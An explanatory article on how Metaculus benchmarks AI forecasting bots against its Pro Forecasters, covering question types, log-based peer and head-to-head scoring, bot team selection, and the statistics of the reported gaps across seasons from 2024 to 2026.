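# How Metaculus scores forecasting bots against its Pro Forecasters

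## The two tournaments and the questions they share

Metaculus is an online platform where people assign probabilities to future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the home page of its AI benchmark, users have made more than 3.2 million predictions in twelve years. In July 2024 Metaculus opened a series of tournaments for bots, which are programs that use one or more AI models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Metaculus' *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* said the aim was to compare the best AI forecasting with the best human forecasting on real-world questions.

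The human side is a group of ten Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus pays to forecast. It chooses them for an excellent record on the platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus also offers their services to clients such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for which they forecast respiratory disease through a season.

Much earlier research tested AI on questions whose answers were already known, so the answers may have been in a model's training data or search results. To avoid this, Metaculus asks only about events that have not happened yet, and it uses new questions in each tournament, or season, so nobody can train a bot on them beforehand. The bots and the Pro Forecasters also answer the same questions, because otherwise whoever got the easier ones would look better.

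Each question has criteria, written in advance, that define what counts as the answer, often by naming a data source. Once the answer is known, the question "resolves" and Metaculus scores the forecasts. If the criteria turn out to be ambiguous or the question has some other problem, Metaculus can annul it so that it doesn't affect anyone's score.

Metaculus gives a Spring 2026 example of each of the three main question types. A binary question has a yes-or-no answer, and the forecaster gives a single probability. One asked whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, and it resolved Yes. In a multiple-choice question, the forecaster divides 100% among several options. One asked where March 2026 would rank in the global temperature record of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The options were warmest March, second or third, fourth to tenth,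 and lower, and it resolved as second or third. A numeric question asks for a quantity, and the forecaster submits a probability distribution, a curve that is higher over likelier values. One asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, and it resolved at $4.103.

### One season: Spring 2026

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, is Metaculus's analysis of the Spring 2026 season, which ran from January 7 to April 15. The bot tournament had 327 questions on topics including elections, company earnings, space and public health. Metaculus annulled 30 of them, which left 297. Outside developers entered 111 of the 173 bots, competing for $50,000. The rest were Metac Bots, simple programs that Metaculus runs as a baseline, each using the same prompt with a different AI model.

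The Pros had their own tournament. Each week Metaculus drew its questions at random from the upcoming bot questions, with some constraints to keep them from bunching together in the schedule. A hand-picked set could have favored one side, even unintentionally. The Pros forecast 100 questions, but one proved too ambiguous to resolve, leaving 99 shared questions: 63 binary, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. The other 198 scored questions went only to the bots, and Metaculus used those questions to choose the bots for the team that faced the Pros.

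The bots received a new question every two hours, day and night, and had an hour and a half to forecast on it. The Pros had three days for each of their questions. On a shared question, the bots' window was the last hour and a half of the Pros' window. The scores use the forecasts in place when both windows closed.

Metaculus kept the Pro tournament private throughout. Otherwise, a bot could have submitted the Pros' forecasts as its own, and the comparison would have measured copying instead of forecasting. Metaculus also hid the bots' forecasts, so the Pros could not use them.

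### What changed between seasons

The format has moved around a good deal since 2024, which complicates any comparison of one season with another.

| Season | Bots | Questions | Shared with the Pros | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | over 300 | 100 planned | binary |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 402 | 122 | binary |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 424 | 100 (96 scored) | binary, numeric, multiple-choice |
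| Q2 2025 | 96 | 348 | 100 (93 scored) | binary, numeric, multiple-choice |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 327 (297 scored) | 100 (99 scored) | binary, numeric, multiple-choice |

In 2024 every question was binary. Metaculus wanted to test how well bots reason about the future, and its complicated software for submitting numeric forecasts would have interfered with that, so it rewrote numeric questions as yes-or-no questions about thresholds. For example, a question about the size of US GDP growth would become one question about whether growth would exceed 2% and another about whether it would exceed 4%. The outcomes of questions about the same quantity tend to be correlated, so a group of them provides less evidence of skill than the same number of unrelated questions. Metaculus therefore gave each one less weight.

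Metaculus displays one of these threshold questions on its benchmark's home page as an example of the bots doing much better than the Pros. The question was whether China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 would be above 18%. The Pros gave this a 6% probability and the bots gave it 62%. The rate was above 18%.

Numeric and multiple-choice questions arrived in the first quarter of 2025, as Wilson and Bash describe in their analysis of that season. Metaculus has since pointed out that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on these types, which may partly explain why the lead grew in 2025. Multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, fell from 17 of the 93 shared questions in Q2 2025 to 9 of the 99 in Spring 2026. This shift helps the bots only slightly. Reweighting the Q2 2025 results for each type to the Spring 2026 mix reduces the Pros' lead of about 20 points by little more than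 one point.

The time limits also changed. In the first season, bots had 24 hours to answer a question, and humans typically had one to three days. By Q2 2025, Metaculus was giving bots two hours and Pros two days. In Spring 2026, bots had 90 minutes and Pros had three days.

The seasons also became longer from Fall 2025, with three a year instead of four. Metaculus called the series AI Benchmarking until February 2026, when it introduced the name FutureEval, which it now uses for the older seasons too. Metaculus planned no new question types for the Summer 2026 season. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the season drew 274 bots and again had ten Pros.

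The published series has no comparison with the Pros for Fall 2025, although 134 bots competed that season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers how developers built those bots. Metaculus' May 2026 synthesis, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, counts four comparisons, ending with Q2 2025. Wilson skips from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026, and neither source gives a reason for the gap.

The reason is unknown. One possibility is that Metaculus changed its human benchmark. *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, a Metaculus post from December 2025, describes a plan to import most questions from the main site in order to compare bots with the Community Prediction, the combined forecast of ordinary users. But that plan also covered Spring 2026, which had Pros. The gap in the record falls in the period when the distance between bots and Pros shrank the most.

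### Features that could tilt the comparison

Several features of the design favor one side or the other, and they do not all point the same way.

The Pros can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments under each question. The bots in the bot team never confer; Metaculus combines their forecasts afterwards. This probably helps the Pros, since one person's discovery can correct nine others. When Metaculus asked the Pros what had improved their forecasting over the seasons, they rated learning to work as a team, and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns, above better AI tools. (They do have AI tools for their research, so the human side of this contest is not humans working unaided.)

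Discussion can also spread a mistake. On the Chinese unemployment question, one Pro wrote, "I agree with other forecasters that the median outcome is a decrease." Metaculus chose that question because the bots won it by so much, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

Metaculus does not adjust the scores for any of this, and arguably should not, given its purpose. It said at the outset that it pays the Pros to get enough human attention on the questions for "the best possible human benchmark", and a team that talks is a stronger benchmark than ten people working alone. A bot team could therefore lose to the Pro team and still be as good as ten equally skilled humans who never spoke to each other.

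The Pros' longer window also favors them, though by less than the difference between three days and ninety minutes suggests. A person needs time to find sources, think and come back later, while a bot can do its research in parallel and finish quickly. According to Metaculus, the prize-winning bots of Fall 2025 made around 28 calls to AI models per question, and the top fifteen spent about $1.40 per question. That workload should fit within ninety minutes, so money or design is more likely than time to limit most bots.

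The better-researched forecast does not always score higher, either. In early 2025 one question asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a tournament on the main site. The Pros looked up the current places of the two Metaculus bots, 277th and 299th, and put the probability at 0.7%. The competing bots failed to find the rankings and forecast 81%. One of the two Metaculus bots finished 25th.

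Forecasting at the last moment gives the bots a small advantage. Each bot starts its research within ninety minutes of the close, so it can pick up anything that happened during the preceding three days, while a Pro who forecast on the first day and did not return is scored on older information. Pros can avoid this by revising their forecasts before the question closes, and being paid makes them more likely to do so, but Metaculus does not report how often they do.

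Developers may also change their bots during a season, such as by switching to a newer AI model or rewriting the prompts after seeing which forecasts went wrong. The winner of the Q2 2025 bot tournament, who goes by Panshul42, replaced one of the bot's models with its successor and rebuilt the way it searched the web. Allowing these changes gives the bots an advantage they wouldn't have if they were frozen on the first day, but Pros also learn during a season, so freezing only the bots would be hard to defend. The result therefore describes bots that people maintain throughout the season, and it cannot be attributed to any particular AI model. The Metac Bots stay the same all season, which makes them a fixed reference point.

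#### Numeric forecasts

The way bots submit forecasts raises two further problems on numeric questions. Each question has an upper and a lower bound, and Metaculus's software rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability between them. Scores depend on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so such a forecast could otherwise receive an enormous penalty. A bot whose forecast is rejected gets no score on the question unless it submits a better one. This favors the bots, and Metaculus acknowledges that they avoid penalties for their worst numeric forecasts. It responds that the web page where humans enter forecasts doesn't allow such bad ones either.

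That answer is partly fair, but a person can redraw a curve that the page rejects, while a badly built bot may just fail. This probably has little effect on the comparison with the Pros, because Metaculus saw the errors mainly in Metac Bots running weaker models, which are unlikely to qualify for a team of the ten best.

The other problem is more serious, because it rewards strong bots. Some questions have only whole-number answers. One asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would report delivering in a month, with a range from 0 to 150. Metaculus first launched some questions like this as continuous, which treated values such as 47.5 aircraft as possible. Developers noticed that a bot could put all its probability on the whole numbers and none in between. This produces a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution", which scores better than a smooth curve even when both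 represent the same forecast of deliveries.

Metaculus divides the range of a numeric forecast into 200 narrow slots. There are only 151 whole numbers from 0 to 150, so 49 slots contain no possible answer, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly puts about a quarter of it on them. Moving that quarter onto the whole numbers raises the probability on the true answer by about a third, with no extra knowledge of Airbus. If only 20 answers were possible, the same shift would raise it tenfold.

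Bots can send such a curve directly to Metaculus's software, whereas a human has to shape it by clicking on a screen. This gives bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. When Metaculus finds an affected question, it converts it to a "discrete" type, which has one slot for each possible answer. The Airbus question now has 152 outcomes, the last being more than 150 deliveries.

Ahead of Spring 2026, Metaculus also announced that it would lower the maximum probability a bot may put in any single slot from 0.59 to 0.2, to match what humans can enter on screen. This limits the height of a single spike but does little to prevent many smaller ones, so the conversions still matter, and they depend on someone noticing the problem. Any case that Metaculus missed would have raised the bots' scores on numeric questions, the only type on which the bot team outscored the Pros in Spring 2026.

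## From the log score to the head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the bot team with the Pro team by a head-to-head score, which it builds up from a simpler measure called the log score. This is the natural logarithm of the probability, p, that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p)

Someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred gets ln(0.8), or −0.22, and someone who gave it 20% gets −1.61. The best possible score is 0, for giving the right outcome 100%, and the worst is minus infinity, for giving it 0%. On a multiple-choice question, p is the probability of the option that turned out to be right. How the forecaster divided the rest among the other options doesn't affect the score.

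### Why Metaculus uses a logarithm

A good scoring rule is what statisticians call "proper", meaning it gives forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believe. The most obvious rule is to use p, the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, as the score, but this rule is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80, and one who reports 0% scores even higher. Under the log score, the forecaster who reports 17% does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the one who reports 5%.

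The same holds for any yes-or-no question. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q, so the expected score peaks at the honest forecast.

### The peer score

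On its own, a log score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the question. The best possible forecast of a coin toss earns −0.69, while a mediocre forecast of something nearly certain might earn −0.05. The peer score deals with this by comparing people who forecast the same question. It is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100 because, Metaculus explains, most users it surveyed preferred scores that go up to 100. With N forecasters,

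peer score = 100 × N/(N − 1) × (ln(p) − the mean of ln(p) over all N forecasters)

The factor N/(N − 1) is there because the mean includes the forecaster's own score, which would otherwise make the difference look too small.

Suppose three people give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20, and their peer scores are +63.4, +20.3 and −83.7. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero because differences from a mean cancel out.

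If all three had given the outcome half as much probability, each log score and the mean would have dropped by 0.69, leaving the peer scores unchanged. By contrast, the bot team's average baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance instead of with other forecasts, fell from 62 to 29 between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Metaculus attributed the drop to the more uncertain questions it had deliberately asked in the fourth quarter, and believed that the bots had become more skilled.

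Peer scores still depend partly on how hard the questions are. When an answer is almost certain, good and mediocre forecasters give nearly the same probability and their scores are close to zero, so a season of easy questions would tend to produce a small gap between bots and Pros. In Q4 2024 Metaculus chose questions for the Pros that were slightly harder than those in the rest of the bot tournament, but in Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 it chose them at random, so the gaps from different seasons may not be quite comparable.

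Peer scores also depend on who else took part. If a fourth person joins the example above with a forecast of 95%, the score of the person who said 60% falls from +20.3 to −1.8, even though their forecast hasn't changed. For the same reason, a bot's peer score against other bots can't show how it compares with people. GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 bot tournament, averaged 18.9, and ordinary users' Community Prediction averages 14.8 on the main site. Metaculus cautions that these scores come from contests against different opponents, so the higher score doesn't necessarily belong to the better forecaster.

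### Scoring a single moment

An ordinary peer score is an average over the whole time a question is open. Each forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the time before someone's first forecast counts as zero. Metaculus does this on its main site to encourage people to keep their forecasts up to date.

Because the Pros have days to forecast and the bots have ninety minutes, Metaculus scores the bot tournament with a spot peer score, which has the same formula as the peer score but counts only the forecasts standing at one moment. In recent seasons that moment has been when the question closes. In the first season it was when the main site revealed the Community Prediction.

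Scoring only the forecast at the close, instead of averaging over time, can change a score a lot. Suppose a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes, and a forecaster says 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. Their baseline score averages +27 over the five days but is +68 at the close. The comparison with the Pros uses the spot version, which gives no credit for reaching the right answer early, so it measures only how good the final forecasts are.

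### Two participants

Metaculus introduced the head-to-head score in 2024 as the peer score from an imaginary tournament with just two participants. With N = 2, the factor N/(N − 1) is 2 and the mean lies halfway between the two log scores. The formula then reduces to

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The other bots in the tournament no longer affect the result, except through Metaculus's choice of which ones join the team. The score is still proper, because the bots cannot change the Pros' log score and so do best, on average, by maximizing their own.

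Suppose the bots put the chance of an event at 70% and the Pros put it at 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), which is −13.4. If it doesn't, the bots had given that outcome 30% and the Pros 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), which is +40.5. When the true chance of the event is 80%, the bots average 0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5, which is −2.6. When it is 70%, they average +2.8. The two teams break even at a true chance of about 75%.

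The worse forecast can therefore get the better score on a single question. In Q4 2024, when the bot team consisted of one bot, pgodzinai, a question asked whether Nvidia would have the world's largest market value at the end of the year. In its comments, the bot put the company's value at $1.2 trillion when it was really $3.6 trillion, and it forecast 3%. The Pros had the right figure and forecast 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot scored +124.3. Another question that season asked whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would never be lower than Anchorage's highest. The bot forecast 12% and the Pros 86%. The question resolved Yes, and the bot scored −196.9.

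#### What an average means

Dividing an average head-to-head score on binary questions by 100 and taking the exponential converts it back into a ratio of probabilities. In Q2 2025, Metaculus reported an average of −14.8 for the bot team on 55 binary questions. Since e to the power −0.148 is 0.86, the bots gave the true outcome about 86% of the probability the Pros gave it.

This 86% is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together instead of adding them, and many different patterns can produce it. The bots might have given the true outcome 86% of the Pros' probability on every question, or they might have matched the Pros on nine questions out of ten and given the true outcome only 23% of the Pros' probability on the tenth. The figure does not mean that the bots were right 86% as often as the Pros.

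Metaculus also illustrates the size of a gap by comparing it to errors against a perfect forecaster. The average head-to-head score in Q4 2024 was −8.9. A forecaster would score about that against a perfect rival if every event had a true chance of 50% and the forecaster randomly predicted either 30% or 70%. Randomly predicting 1.9% or 27% when the true chance is 10% would give about the same score. These are large errors for a professional to make routinely, so even a single-digit gap can represent a real difference in skill.

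### Numeric questions

A numeric question can have so many possible answers that the probability of any exact value is practically zero. Metaculus therefore replaces the probability in the log score with a probability density, which is the height of the forecaster's curve at the value that occurred. It measures height on a scale where a flat curve over a question's whole range is at about 1, so a height of 4 means roughly four times the density of a forecast that treats every value as equally likely. (For questions that Metaculus has converted to the discrete type, it uses the probability of the answer itself.)

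Only the height of the forecast curve at the true value counts. The April gasoline price was $4.103, and a narrow curve that ended at $4.05 would have scored no better than one that ended at $3.50. Many users find this strange. Metaculus considered scores that give credit for being close, which can also be proper. Its user survey was fairly split, and it kept the existing method.

Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, so a forecaster who ruled out the true value gets ln(0.01) instead of an infinite penalty. It also limits how sharp a curve can be by capping its height at about 35. If the answer falls outside the question's range, where there is no curve, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end of the range, as it would for a binary question.

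Numeric peer scores have one more adjustment. Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* gives the most extreme peer scores as ±691 for binary questions and ±408 for continuous ones. The binary limit follows from the formula, because forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, and 100 × ln(0.999/0.001) is 691. The same calculation for densities, 100 × ln(35/0.01), gives 816, twice the published limit, so Metaculus must halve peer scores on continuous questions. It also halves their baseline scores, having chosen that divisor so that numeric and binary questions would have roughly the same average score.

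Metaculus probably halves the numeric head-to-head scores too, though this is less certain. It defines them as spot peer scores with two participants, which implies halving. The documentation for *aib-analysis*, the code behind the comparisons, also suggests this, since it describes every analysis as a simulated tournament and adds that "even a comparison of 2 people is a tournament". But Metaculus gives a head-to-head formula only for binary questions, and the documentation doesn't mention halving.

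How to read the numeric results depends on whether Metaculus halves the scores. If the bots' density at the true value is 6 and the Pros' is 4, the bots score +20.3 with halving and +40.5 without it. In Spring 2026, the bot team averaged +3.47 on numeric questions. This would mean that the team gave the true values about 7% more density than the Pros did if Metaculus halved the scores, and about 3.5% more if it did not. For the same reason, an average over all question types cannot be converted exactly into a ratio of probabilities.

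### The cost of a confident miss

A drawback of log scores is that one confident mistake can wipe out a long run of small gains. Suppose the Pros say 99% on a series of questions and the bots say 99.9%. Each time the likely outcome happens, the bots gain 0.9 points. The first time it doesn't, they lose 230 points and need about 254 further successes to recover.

This has affected rankings. In September 2024, partway through the first season, a Metaculus bot called mf-bot-3 stood 40th on the bot leaderboard, partly because of a question about whether the song "Rockstar" would win a music award. The median bot forecast 62% and mf-bot-3 forecast 1%. The song won, and mf-bot-3 lost 383 points. The Pros had not forecast that question, so it did not count in the head-to-head comparison, where the same bot stood first. Metaculus attributed such differences in rankings mostly to noise. It also observed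 that its bots did very well more than 90% of the time but occasionally made catastrophically bad forecasts, which is the pattern that a log score penalizes most.

The penalty looks less arbitrary when you consider that a 99.9% forecast means expecting one failure in a thousand. If that rate is correct, the bots in the example gain an average of 0.7 points per question, even counting their rare misses. If the true rate is one in a hundred, they lose an average of 1.4 points per question, as they should, because the Pros' 99% was right. A smaller penalty for misses, with everything else unchanged, would let forecasters gain by exaggerating their confidence.

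That defense applies to averages over very many questions, but a season has only about a hundred. A forecaster who says 99.9% when 99% is right has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent questions without a miss, and would then score better than a rival who said 99%. The limits on forecasts cap the loss from an unlucky miss, but a single worst-case score of −691 would still lower the average over 99 questions by 7 points. That is far more than the Pros' lead of 1.25 in Spring 2026, or the 0.26 that Wilson reported for the summer. Such a score is very unlikely, because the Pros would have to give the right answer the highest probability the rules allow, and the bots' combined forecast would have to give it the lowest.

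Large margins can also favor the bots. In Spring 2026 the Pros had the better score on 64% of the shared questions, but the overall result was close to even because many of the bots' wins were bigger. A side can win most of the questions without forecasting better overall. In the example with forecasts of 70% and 80%, if the true chance is 75%, the Pros win three questions out of four and the average is almost exactly zero. The side that makes bolder forecasts tends to win often by a little and lose occasionally by a lot, so counting wins would favor bold forecasts whether or not the boldness was justified.

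#### The Brier score

The best-known alternative is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. It is also proper. If the bot forecasts 70%, the Pros forecast 80%, and the true chance is 80%, the Pros again score better, by 0.01 on average.

The Brier and log scores differ mainly near 0% and 100%. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores differ by 2.3, or 230 head-to-head points. Metaculus prefers the log score because one of its main aims is to forecast rare but consequential events, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% can matter a great deal.

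The Brier and log scores both favor a perfect forecaster, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect ones is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 3%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 12%. The first gets the better Brier score on average, because 0.1% is closer to 3%. But the second gets the better log score on average, by about 2 head-to-head points, because the first loses so many points when the event happens. That difference is larger than the gap between the teams in either 2026 season, so the choice of score could decide which team finishes ahead in a contest this close.

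## Building the teams and measuring the uncertainty

A head-to-head score compares two forecasts, so Metaculus has to reduce the bots' forecasts to one and the ten Pros' forecasts to another. It then has to judge whether the average gap between the two over about a hundred questions reflects skill or luck.

### Choosing the bots

The Pro team is all ten Pros who took part. Metaculus chooses the bot team through a "qualification tournament" within the season. In Spring 2026, it excluded the 100 questions that the Pros also received, ranked the bots by total spot peer score on the rest, and put the top ten on the team.

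Ranking by total score instead of average score favors bots that answer most of the questions. A bot called futuresearch had an average that would have put it in the top five of the Spring tournament, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. With so few questions, its high average could easily have been luck.

Leaving out the shared questions prevents a selection bias. Every bot's score is partly luck, and the bots at the top of a ranking tend to have been luckier than the rest. If Metaculus picked the team using the same questions on which it compared the team with the Pros, that luck would count as skill. Suppose all 173 bots were equally good and chance typically moved each one's average over 99 questions by 3 points, roughly what GreeneiBot2's confidence interval implies. The ten highest averages would then be about 6 points too high. The real bias would be smaller, since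 bots differ in skill and many share the same AI models and therefore the same luck. But the Pros led by only 1.25 points, so a much smaller bias could still have changed the winner.

The rule changed the bot team in Spring 2026. Two bots in the top ten of the full tournament, cassi and jonahSingerbot, missed the team because they ranked lower on the bot-only questions, and laertes and nostreambot took their places. On the shared questions, cassi and jonahSingerbot reached the top 20 of a joint ranking of bots and Pros, while laertes and nostreambot did not. Picking the team from the full leaderboard would probably have made the bots look better than they are.

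Some luck on the bot-only questions can still carry over to the shared ones. Metaculus draws both from the same weekly batches, so both may include questions that depend on the same event. For example, a correct guess about a jump in oil prices could get a bot onto the team and then help it again against the Pros.

### Combining the forecasts

On binary questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. For a team of ten, that is the average of the fifth and sixth highest forecasts, so one bot that forecasts 1% when the rest forecast about 60% barely changes the median.

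On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median forecast for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three bots forecast 60/30/10, 50/20/30 and 20/50/30 on a question with three options. The medians are 50%, 30% and 30%, which add up to 110%, so the team's forecast is about 45%, 27% and 27%.

On numeric questions, Metaculus averages the heights of the members' curves, which statisticians call a mixture of distributions. If half the bots expect gasoline to cost around $4.00 and the other half around $4.20, the team's curve may have two humps instead of a single one at $4.10. A team's log score on a numeric question can't be worse than the average log score of its members, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. A team that uses the median can score worse than its members' average. For example, if three bots give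 10%, 10% and 90% to an event that happens, the median scores −2.30, while the bots average −1.57.

When a bot misses a question, perhaps because its AI provider has an outage, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the remaining bots. Preseen-Chestnut, a member of the Spring team, answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions, so the "ten-bot team" often had fewer than ten bots.

### How many bots to include

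In 2024 Metaculus let the data decide the size of the team. Metaculus ranked the bots in Q3 by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around their average peer score, again on bot-only questions. It took the ten best, calculated the median forecast for teams of two to ten, and chose the size with the highest baseline score. This produced a team of nine. (Metaculus later found an error in the calculation: ten bots had actually done best, though it said the difference was immaterial.)

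In Q4, the same procedure, now allowing a team of one, chose pgodzinai alone. Its baseline score on the bot-only questions was 29.04, against 28.43 for the top two bots together and 26.27 for all ten. Allowing a single bot was sensible, since adding weaker bots to a clearly superior one may only make the forecasts worse. But the 0.61-point margin over the two-bot team is small enough to be luck, and choosing one bot means that the Q4 result compares one bot with ten people. Wilson and Bash replaced the procedure with the current top-ten rule in Q1 2025 and report that they chose the new rule before they knew the results.

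Later tests suggest that a small team is better than either a single bot or a crowd. In Spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then leveled off at about 50. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among teams of two to ten were well within the noise. Choosing four bots based on that score would also bring back the selection bias, because the test used the shared questions.

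In Summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. A median cancels out errors in different directions, but not errors that most members share, and adding weak bots adds more shared errors. The near-parity of 2026 therefore applies to the best few percent of the bots, just as the Pros are a small selection of human forecasters.

### The confidence interval

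Once each team has a forecast, every shared question yields one head-to-head score. Metaculus averages these scores and calculates a 95% confidence interval:

average ± t × s/√n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary from question to question. Dividing s by √n gives the standard error, which is how much chance typically moves the average score. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, a bell curve with slightly wider tails than the normal distribution to account for s being an estimate. For 99 questions, t is 1.98.

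In the published Spring 2026 results, the average was −1.25 and the interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points on either side. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98 gives a standard error of about 1.8, and multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.

The p-value is the probability of a Pro lead at least this large if the two teams were equally good. The average is 0.69 standard errors below zero, and the t-distribution gives a probability of about 0.25 for a result that low or lower. Metaculus reported 0.247.

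The table shows the results of this arithmetic for every season. The standard errors, the standard deviations, and whichever p-value Metaculus left out are reconstructions, not Metaculus's own numbers.

| Season | Standard error | Standard deviation | One-sided p | Two-sided p | Test in Metaculus's headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 5.3 | 57 | 0.018 | 0.036 | two-sided |
| Q4 2024 | 5.0 | 49 | 0.04 | 0.079 | two-sided |
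| Q1 2025 | 5.4 | 53 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | one-sided |
| Q2 2025 | 4.3 | 42 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | one-sided |
| Spring 2026 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.247 | 0.49 | one-sided |
| Summer 2026 | about 3.2 | about 32 | 0.47 | 0.935 | two-sided |

The interval for Spring 2026 is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of questions barely changed, because the standard deviation fell from about 42 to 18. On a binary question, a score of 42 in either direction means that one team gave the outcome about 1.5 times the other's probability, while a score of 18 means about 1.2 times. So the two teams' forecasts had moved much closer together on individual questions, not just on average. Either better bots or questions that left less room for disagreement would explain this.

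The Summer 2026 figures are rougher. An average of −0.26 with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2, and the standard deviation of 32 assumes about 100 shared questions. The difference between the two seasons has a standard error of about 3.7, the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The improvement of 0.99 points since the spring would then have a p-value of about 0.79, close to the 0.784 Wilson reports, which supports the estimated standard error for the summer. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average, but its 95% interval is wider, at roughly −6.5 to 6.

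The same method shows that the 18.8-point improvement from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026 is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of questions. The standard error is about 4.7 points, which gives a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.0001. Changes in the format or the kinds of questions could still explain the improvement.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test checks only for a lead by the Pros. When the Pros are ahead, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so it is more likely to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

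Metaculus has switched between one-sided and two-sided tests. Its 2024 analyses describe two-sided tests, and two-sided p-values calculated from the published intervals match the reported 0.036 for Q3 and, within rounding, 0.079 for Q4. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) gives both versions in the body, but its headline finding for Q1 2025 is a one-sided p-value of 0.001. Metaculus used one-sided tests for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, and went back to a two-sided test in the summer.

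The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test changes whether the result is significant in only one season. Metaculus found that the Pros' lead of 8.9 points in Q4 2024 was not significant (p = 0.079). A one-sided test, which it used in the next three comparisons, would have given a p-value of about 0.04 and made the lead significant. Metaculus leaves Q4 2024 off its list of clear wins for the Pros, but it holds every season to the same standard. The whole 95% interval must lie below zero, which is equivalent to a two-sided test at 5%.

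Mixing the tests also makes the 2026 seasons hard to compare at a glance. The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided, equivalent to 0.49 on a two-sided test, while the summer p-value of 0.935 is already two-sided. A one-sided test made some sense when everyone expected the Pros to win. Now that the bots could plausibly be ahead, a two-sided test is the better choice.

### Correlated questions and extreme scores

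All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but some are not. In Q3 2024, Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on September 29, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. Two of the answers usually determine the third. In 2024 Metaculus corrected for this by giving related questions less weight. Its Q4 test used 96 weighted questions, from 122 that both sides were asked.

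Since 2025, every shared question has had a weight of 1, and only some bot-only questions have had lower weights. The weights hardly affect which bots make the team. When Metaculus removed them in Spring 2026, the same ten bots qualified, with eighth and tenth place swapped.

Correlation between questions could matter more for the interval. Asking for a number directly has removed the need for most groups of questions about different thresholds, but questions about gasoline, inflation and airline profits can still all depend on the price of oil. If the 99 Spring questions came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between the scores within each group, the standard error would be about 26% larger and the interval would run from about −5.8 to 3.3. Nobody has published an estimate of the real correlation, but the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

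Using the t-distribution also means assuming that the average behaves as if the scores followed a bell curve. With about a hundred questions, this is usually a fair approximation even if the scores don't follow one, but it works less well when a few scores are extreme. Metaculus described the Q2 2025 scores as having "fat tails on both sides", meaning that very large wins and losses were more common than a bell curve would predict. For numeric questions alone, Metaculus gave no interval in Q2 2025 or Spring 2026, because the samples were small and the scores failed a Shapiro test, a standard check for a bell-shaped distribution.

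One extreme score can widen the interval as well as move the average. If one ordinary score in Spring 2026 had been −196.9, the score on the 2024 question about Miami and Anchorage, the average would have been about −3.2, the standard deviation would have been 27 instead of 18, and the interval would have run from about −8.6 to 2.1. A season that happens to have no such extreme score produces a narrow interval, which can make the bots look more reliable than they are. A few very large scores might also explain why the summer's standard error was so much larger than the spring's.

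### What a result that is "not significant" leaves open

The Pros led by 8.9 points in Q4 2024 and by 1.25 in Spring 2026, but neither lead was statistically significant. This means only that the data can't rule out a gap of zero, which is true of any sample that is small or noisy enough. The Spring interval includes both a Pro lead of almost 5 points and a bot lead of more than 2. Metaculus warns that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

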